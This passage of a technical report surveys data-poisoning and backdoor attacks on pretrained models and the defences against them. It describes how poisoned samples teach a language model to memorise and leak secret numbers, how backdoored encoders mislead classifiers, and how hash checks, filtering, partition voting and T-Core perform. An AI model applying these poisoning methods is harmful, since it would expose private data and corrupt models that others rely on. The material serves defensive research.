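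Owners can also expose their data by using other components from strangers. *Be Cautious When Merging Unfamiliar LLMs* (2025) describes a language model designed to extract private information from any model that a user merges with it. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) concerns attacks through the code that comes with a model. An attacker who only adds samples to a pretraining set cannot use either route.

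### Teaching a language model to leak secrets

*Teach LLMs to Phish* (Panda, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to showing a privacy harm from injected upstream data alone. The attacker wants to learn a secret, such as a credit card number, that a company will later include in its fine-tuning text, and can guess roughly what text will surround it.

The attacker adds short, harmless-looking texts that end in made-up numbers, such as a biography of Alexander Hamilton followed by a false card number. Training on these texts teaches the model to memorise numbers in that position. When a company fine-tunes the model on a real customer's details, the model memorises the real number, and the attacker retrieves it by submitting similar text.

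With 50 random sentences as poison, the attack recovered a complete 12-digit secret about 10% of the time, but it never succeeded without poison. The rate rose to as much as 50% when the attacker knew some of the text surrounding the secret. Larger models leaked more, and a secret that appeared twice was much easier to extract than one that appeared once.

These rates come from tests in which the poison entered after pretraining had finished, one text per training step. An outsider who poisons pretraining can't time it to arrive so close to the secret. Panda and colleagues report that the tendency to memorise also persists for thousands of steps when the poison is in the pretraining data, but an owner's model may go through far more training between the poison and the secret. The researchers also let the attacker try to extract the secret at every training step, whereas a real attacker would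 have to wait for the finished model.

More recent work has recovered secrets at higher rates with an attacker who can add samples to the dataset containing the secret but never sees the secret. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) adds records with the same format as the secret but different numbers. Each record follows an optimised string of words that makes ordinary training push the model away from the false number. The true number becomes the only one in its neighbourhood with a low loss, and the model memorises it. The attack recovered up to 86% of secrets from language models without control over the training.

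Both attacks pose less risk to the skin clinic, because they depend on a model that can output what it has memorised. The clinic's classifier can output only "benign" or "malignant", so it can't reproduce a patient's details.

### Harms by attacker power

For owners of image classifiers, errors are the only harm in the table that researchers have produced solely by adding samples to the pretraining set. The last column shows whether the effect persisted after training on clean data.

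| Harm to the owner | Attacker's power in the experiment | Evidence | Survived clean fine-tuning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors when a trigger is present | Injected upstream data alone | Pictures added to ImageNet | Yes, most reliably with frozen features |
| Model performs a task for the attacker | Poison in the victim's own data | *Get a Model! Model Hijacking Attack Against Machine Learning Models* | Not tested |
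| Model performs a task for the attacker | Control of training and weights | He and colleagues | Not part of the scenario |
| Attacker learns whether a person or group is in the data | Control of the provider's training | Tian | Yes, with a frozen feature extractor |
| Attacker learns how common a property is | Poison in the victim's own data | Chase and colleagues | Not tested |
| Attacker learns whether a known record is in the data | Control of the pretrained weights | Wen and colleagues | Yes |
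| Attacker recovers whole training examples | Control of the pretrained weights | Feng and Tramèr | Yes, including full fine-tuning |
| Language model reveals a secret number | Injected data, added after pretraining in the main tests | Panda and colleagues | Reported for thousands of steps |
| Language model reveals a secret number | Poison in the victim's own data | Al Mamun and colleagues | Not tested |

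## Tests of defences by providers and owners

A provider can look for poison before training, limit its influence during training, or try to remove it before releasing the model. An owner can work only with the released weights and its own data. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that defences applied after training generally need the weights and a small clean dataset. The skin clinic has both. Few researchers have tested a defence against labelled samples added to a pretraining set, so most of the evidence comes from related attacks.

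### Checking downloads against recorded hashes

The publisher of a list of web addresses can record a hash of each picture when compiling the list. The hash changes if the file does, so a provider that downloads the pictures later can compute the hashes again and discard any picture that doesn't match. This keeps out pictures swapped in by someone who buys an expired domain, as long as the attacker can't change the list of hashes too.

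The hash check doesn't stop poison that was already present when the publisher recorded the hashes. If an attacker posts a picture of a cat with a yellow square before the publisher's crawl, it gets a valid hash. A provider that collects new data from the web has no earlier record to compare it with.

Hash checks can also discard a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million had the same hash as in 2018. A strict check would reject 62% of the available pictures, although a website may only have resized or compressed them. A perceptual hash, which stays similar for pictures that look alike, would keep more of them, but an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches that of the original.

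Hashes offer no protection if nobody checks them. The face datasets PubFig and FaceScrub already included hashes, but only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them.

For datasets copied from a site that anyone can edit, the publisher can wait before finalising the copy and include any corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Past edits to English Wikipedia suggest that a one-day wait would catch about 90% of malicious edits, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. The defence relies on editors recognising an edit as malicious, which is less likely when the edit adds a correctly labelled photo of a whippet with a square on it.

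### Filtering the collected data

Some filters compare each sample's label with those of the most similar samples, and remove or relabel the sample if most of them differ. This would probably catch a few cats labelled "whippet" among thousands of ordinary cats, but not a real whippet with a yellow square. It might also miss a large batch of similar poisoned pictures, because each one's nearest neighbours would be other poisoned pictures with the same false label. The 1,300 false bananas that Liu and colleagues added to ImageNet could escape such a filter for this reason.

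Other filters train an initial model and remove samples with unusual features. *PoisonedEncoder* notes that attackers can design poison to get past many of these filters, and that one well-known method may need an upper limit on the poisoned fraction, which a provider rarely knows. A third approach, Reject on Negative Impact, removes samples that noticeably raise the model's error rate. Backdoor samples are hard to find this way because they barely affect accuracy on clean pictures.

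When only a small share of the data is poisoned, a filter's false alarms can remove many clean samples for each poisoned one it catches. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested several filters in *Secure Transfer Learning* on an owner's poisoned fine-tuning data, where poison made up 20% of one class. One filter, activation clustering, groups the samples in each class by their features. It found 71.92% of the samples with a patch trigger and wrongly removed 5.61% of the clean ones. When the trigger was a faint pattern blended over the whole picture, it found none of the poisoned samples.

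At the rates for the patch trigger, a provider with 128 poisoned photographs in ImageNet would discard about 72,000 clean photographs and still keep 36 poisoned ones. The actual rates could be better, because a provider trains every layer, while these tests trained only the model's last layers, which makes clean and poisoned samples harder to separate. The rates could also be worse, because 128 samples are much fewer than 20% of a class and so harder to detect.

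Filtering can fail even when the defender knows exactly how the attack works. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned instruction data for language models survived 11 data-level defences.

### Limiting the effect of each sample

A provider can instead accept that some poisoned samples will get through and limit how much each one can change the model. Differential privacy does this by capping each sample's effect on a training step and adding random noise, but its guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned samples grows. If one added sample can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most 1.1, then 128 samples could change it by a factor of up to 1.1^128, or about 200,000. A limit that high guarantees almost no protection, though the noise may still weaken the attack in practice.

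*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method that gives a useful guarantee against larger numbers of samples. The provider divides its dataset into k non-overlapping parts and trains a classifier on each. The classifiers then vote on every new picture.

The provider assigns each sample to a part with a hash function that depends only on that sample. An added sample therefore goes into one part and can affect only one classifier, however extreme its picture or label. The training procedure must also give the same result each time it runs on the same part.

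Suppose 1,000 classifiers vote on a photograph, with 600 votes for "whippet", 300 for "greyhound" and 100 for other classes. At worst, one added sample changes a vote from "whippet" to "greyhound", which narrows the gap between them by two. After 150 such changes, each class has 450 votes. The method breaks ties in favour of the class that comes first in the provider's list, so the answer is guaranteed not to change with up to 150 added samples if "whippet" comes before "greyhound", and up to 149 if it comes after.

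In general, if class c wins with n_c votes, the number of samples that the attacker can add without changing the answer is at least

ρ = ⌊(n_c − max(n_c′ + t_c′)) / 2⌋,

where the maximum is over every other class c′. The tie-break term t_c′ is 1 if c′ comes before c in the list and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. The theorem counts an altered sample as one removal and one addition, so a guarantee against 150 additions covers only 75 alterations.

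The guarantee also covers backdoors, because it applies to any picture the classifiers receive, including one with a trigger. But it covers only errors caused by poisoned training data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the trigger must not already fool classifiers trained on clean data. A sticker that covers most of a lesion, for example, could cause an error even without poisoning.

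Levine and Feizi measured how many added samples the method could tolerate for at least half the test pictures. The number was over 500 for the handwritten digits in MNIST (about 0.8% of the training set), 20 for 43 classes of German traffic signs, and nine for CIFAR-10 (0.018% of the training photographs).

They also designed a version for attackers who can change labels but not pictures. Each classifier trains on all the pictures but uses only the labels in its own part, which makes the classifiers more accurate. This version tolerated more than 300 false labels on CIFAR-10. It does not apply to an attacker who adds pictures, because every classifier would train on them.

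### Why partitioning is difficult for pretraining

The main drawback of this method is lower accuracy. If a provider divided ImageNet into 1,000 parts, each classifier would train on about 1,281 images, or roughly one per class. With 100 parts, each classifier would have about 13 images per class, but even a unanimous vote would protect against at most 50 added samples. The provider would also have to store every classifier and run them all on each new image.

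Later work improves the method without removing this trade-off. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) splits the data into smaller parts and trains each classifier on several of them, so the classifiers' data overlap. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes, roughly, that if a learner needs at least n clean samples to answer correctly, a defence for a dataset of N samples can tolerate at most on the order of N/n poisoned samples. If the conjecture is true, partitioning with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and tasks that need a lot of data would be hard to protect by any method.

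The guarantee also doesn't automatically extend to the owner's model, because it applies to a vote among the provider's classifiers on the provider's classes. If the clinic downloads just one of those classifiers, there is no vote, and a single poisoned sample could have affected that classifier.

To keep the protection, the provider would have to release all the networks, and the clinic would have to fine-tune each one separately on clean data and combine their predictions by vote. Each added upstream sample could then change at most one fine-tuned model, even with full fine-tuning. However, the clinic would have to maintain 1,000 models instead of one, each built on a weak feature extractor.

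### Five defences against PoisonedEncoder

*PoisonedEncoder* tests a version of this approach and four other defences against an attack on unlabelled pretraining data. The provider uses contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to produce similar features for two random crops of the same picture. The attacker combines the target picture and a picture from the class it wants the target mistaken for, side by side in one image. When one crop shows the target and the other shows the chosen class, training makes their features similar. A classifier built on the encoder then tends to assign the target to that class.

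In the main test, the attacker added 500 poisoned pictures to CIFAR-10's 50,000. The owner froze the encoder and trained a classifier on clean pictures from STL-10, another ten-class dataset. The classifier gave the attacker's chosen answer in eight of ten trials, each with a different target. The attack also succeeded in 70% of trials when the provider pretrained on ImageNet with 1% of the pictures poisoned and the owner's task was to detect face masks. A backdoor version made the STL-10 classifier give the chosen answer for 96.54% of pictures with a trigger.

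The table shows how each defence affected the attack on single pictures and the accuracy of the owner's STL-10 classifier, which was 71.5% without a defence.

| Defence | Effect on the attack | Cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicates and suspiciously similar groups of pictures | Effective against the original attack | Missed nearly all the poison when the attacker cropped the pictures at random before combining them |
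| Stop training early | Lower success | Lower accuracy |
| Train 100 encoders on random samples of 500 pictures and let the finished classifiers vote | No successes | Accuracy fell to 43.1% |
| Pretrain without random cropping | Success fell from 80% to 10% | Accuracy fell to 39.1% |
| Train the finished encoder further on clean pretraining pictures | Lower success | Little loss of accuracy, but needs a large clean dataset |

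The vote among 100 classifiers shows that a provider and an owner can combine separately pretrained encoders. The attack probably failed because each encoder trained on too few poisoned pictures to learn the false association. With 500 poisoned pictures in the pretraining set, a random sample of 500 would contain about five of them. Nearly all the encoders would therefore have trained on some poison, far more than a vote among 100 could provably tolerate, so the defence's success wasn't due to a mathematical guarantee.

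A provider that pretrains on class labels could use the vote, early stopping and further training on clean data. Removing random crops would probably help much less, because a classifier learns which features should be similar from labels rather than from crops, as contrastive learning does. Further training on clean data was the only one of the five defences that weakened the attack without clearly reducing accuracy or being easy to evade. But a provider with a large, carefully checked dataset could have pretrained on that dataset instead.

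### What owners can do with the released weights

The simplest defence for an owner is to fine-tune the whole model on clean data, though this worked better in CleanCLIP than in the ImageNet experiments. An owner who knows the trigger can also balance the training data against it, as in those experiments. Neither defence helps much if the owner can train only the last layer and doesn't know the trigger.

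Owners can also scan the weights for channels that may carry a backdoor. A channel is a part of a layer that responds to a particular feature. If it carries a backdoor, its output should change sharply when the trigger appears. Owners who don't have the trigger can't measure that change, but they can calculate an upper limit on it from the weights. Channel Lipschitz Pruning removes channels whose limit is unusually high for their layer.

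Zhang and colleagues tried this method on poisoned encoders with removal thresholds from 0 to 10 standard deviations above the average. No threshold made the attack fail while keeping the owner's model accurate. In an encoder whose attacker had trained the backdoor directly into the weights, the channels with the highest limits were not reliably the ones that responded to the trigger. The match was closer in a classifier trained from scratch on data with false labels and a patch trigger. An honest provider's poisoned classifier is more like that classifier than the encoder, so the failure on encoders doesn't show whether scanning would work on the provider's classifier.

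The same researchers designed a defence called T-Core, short for Trusted Core. It starts by looking for clean data and useful channels instead of trying to recognise every kind of poison. The owner has no access to the pretraining data and doesn't know whether its own training data are clean. T-Core works in four steps:

1. It picks about 1% of the samples in each class that look most typical. These samples must belong to the largest cluster in every layer examined, and have the same neighbours from one layer to the next.
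2. It trains the model on deliberately wrong labels for this trusted set, together with the remaining data under their given labels. Clean samples outside the set then tend to have the highest loss, so T-Core adds those to the set.
3. It damages the model's accuracy by changing a small number of scaling weights, then finds which channels best restore accuracy on the trusted set. It keeps about 90% of the channels and resets the rest.
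4. It trains the reset channels and the new final layers on the trusted set, and gradually adds more of the owner's data.

An owner whose data are clean, such as the skin clinic, could skip the first two steps. The researchers tested this case separately with five attacks on the encoder. The next table shows examples in which the owner had clean data and trained the reset channels along with the final layers. The success rate is the share of triggered pictures for which the model gave the attacker's chosen answer.

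| Attack | Pretraining data | Owner's data | Accuracy, before and after | Success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 76.58%, 76.26% | 98.51%, 0.90% |
| DRUPE | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 71.85%, 72.06% | 97.72%, 2.04% |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 75.31%, 62.42% | 44.90%, 0.74% |
| SSLBackdoor | ImageNet | Ten ImageNet classes | 82.85%, 85.76% | 36.48%, 2.73% |
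| CorruptEncoder | ImageNet | Ten ImageNet classes | 82.35%, 84.53% | 58.46%, 0.36% |

In BadEncoder and DRUPE, the attacker changes the encoder's weights directly. The other three attacks poison unlabelled pretraining data, so they are closer to injection. They were less successful even without a defence.

T-Core stopped nearly all the chosen answers, but accuracy fell by 13 percentage points in the CTRL test. Retraining the reset channels was important for accuracy. Against BadEncoder, accuracy fell from 76.58% to 64.46% when the owner removed the suspicious channels and then trained only the final layers.

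The researchers also tested the complete method against seven ways of poisoning the owner's data, and against attacks that poisoned both the encoder and the owner's data with the same trigger. They report attack success rates below 10% in every test. The encoders were pretrained without labels, so the results do not directly cover a provider whose labelled data contained poison. The success rates count only misclassifications as the attacker's chosen class, so other errors could remain.

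### What an owner can and cannot establish

Without the pretraining data, the clinic can still measure its model's accuracy on photographs it has checked. It can also add a suspected trigger to them, such as a ruler or a yellow sticker, and compare the model's errors with those of a model built on different pretrained weights. If the trigger causes many more errors in one model, the clinic has a reason to reject that model, but not proof of poisoning, because the fence experiments showed that ordinary pretraining data can cause similar errors.

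The clinic can't rule out a trigger. A 5-by-5 patch of black or white pixels has about 33.6 million possible patterns, and a trigger could also be any object, colour or texture. A hash or digital signature can confirm that the clinic downloaded the provider's original weights, but not that the provider trained them on clean data.

### Official guidance and legal duties

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks discusses hash checks, data filtering and training methods that resist poisoning. According to the taxonomy, building models that withstand poisoned components from suppliers is an open problem. The taxonomy is voluntary guidance and places no legal duty on providers or owners.

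*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the American agencies NSA, CISA and the FBI with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, covers both datasets and pretrained models. It advises organisations to track where their data came from and verify it with hashes. It also says that developers of foundation models should be able to give assurances about their data sources and certify that the training data contained no known compromised data, and that owners should be cautious about models without such assurances. This advice is also voluntary, and a provider could honestly certify data that contains poison it has not detected.

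Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks that manipulate training data or pretrained components. This legal duty falls on the system's "provider", which in the Act means whoever puts the finished system on the market or into service under its own name. The provider may be the model owner, even if the poison entered through another company's pretraining data.
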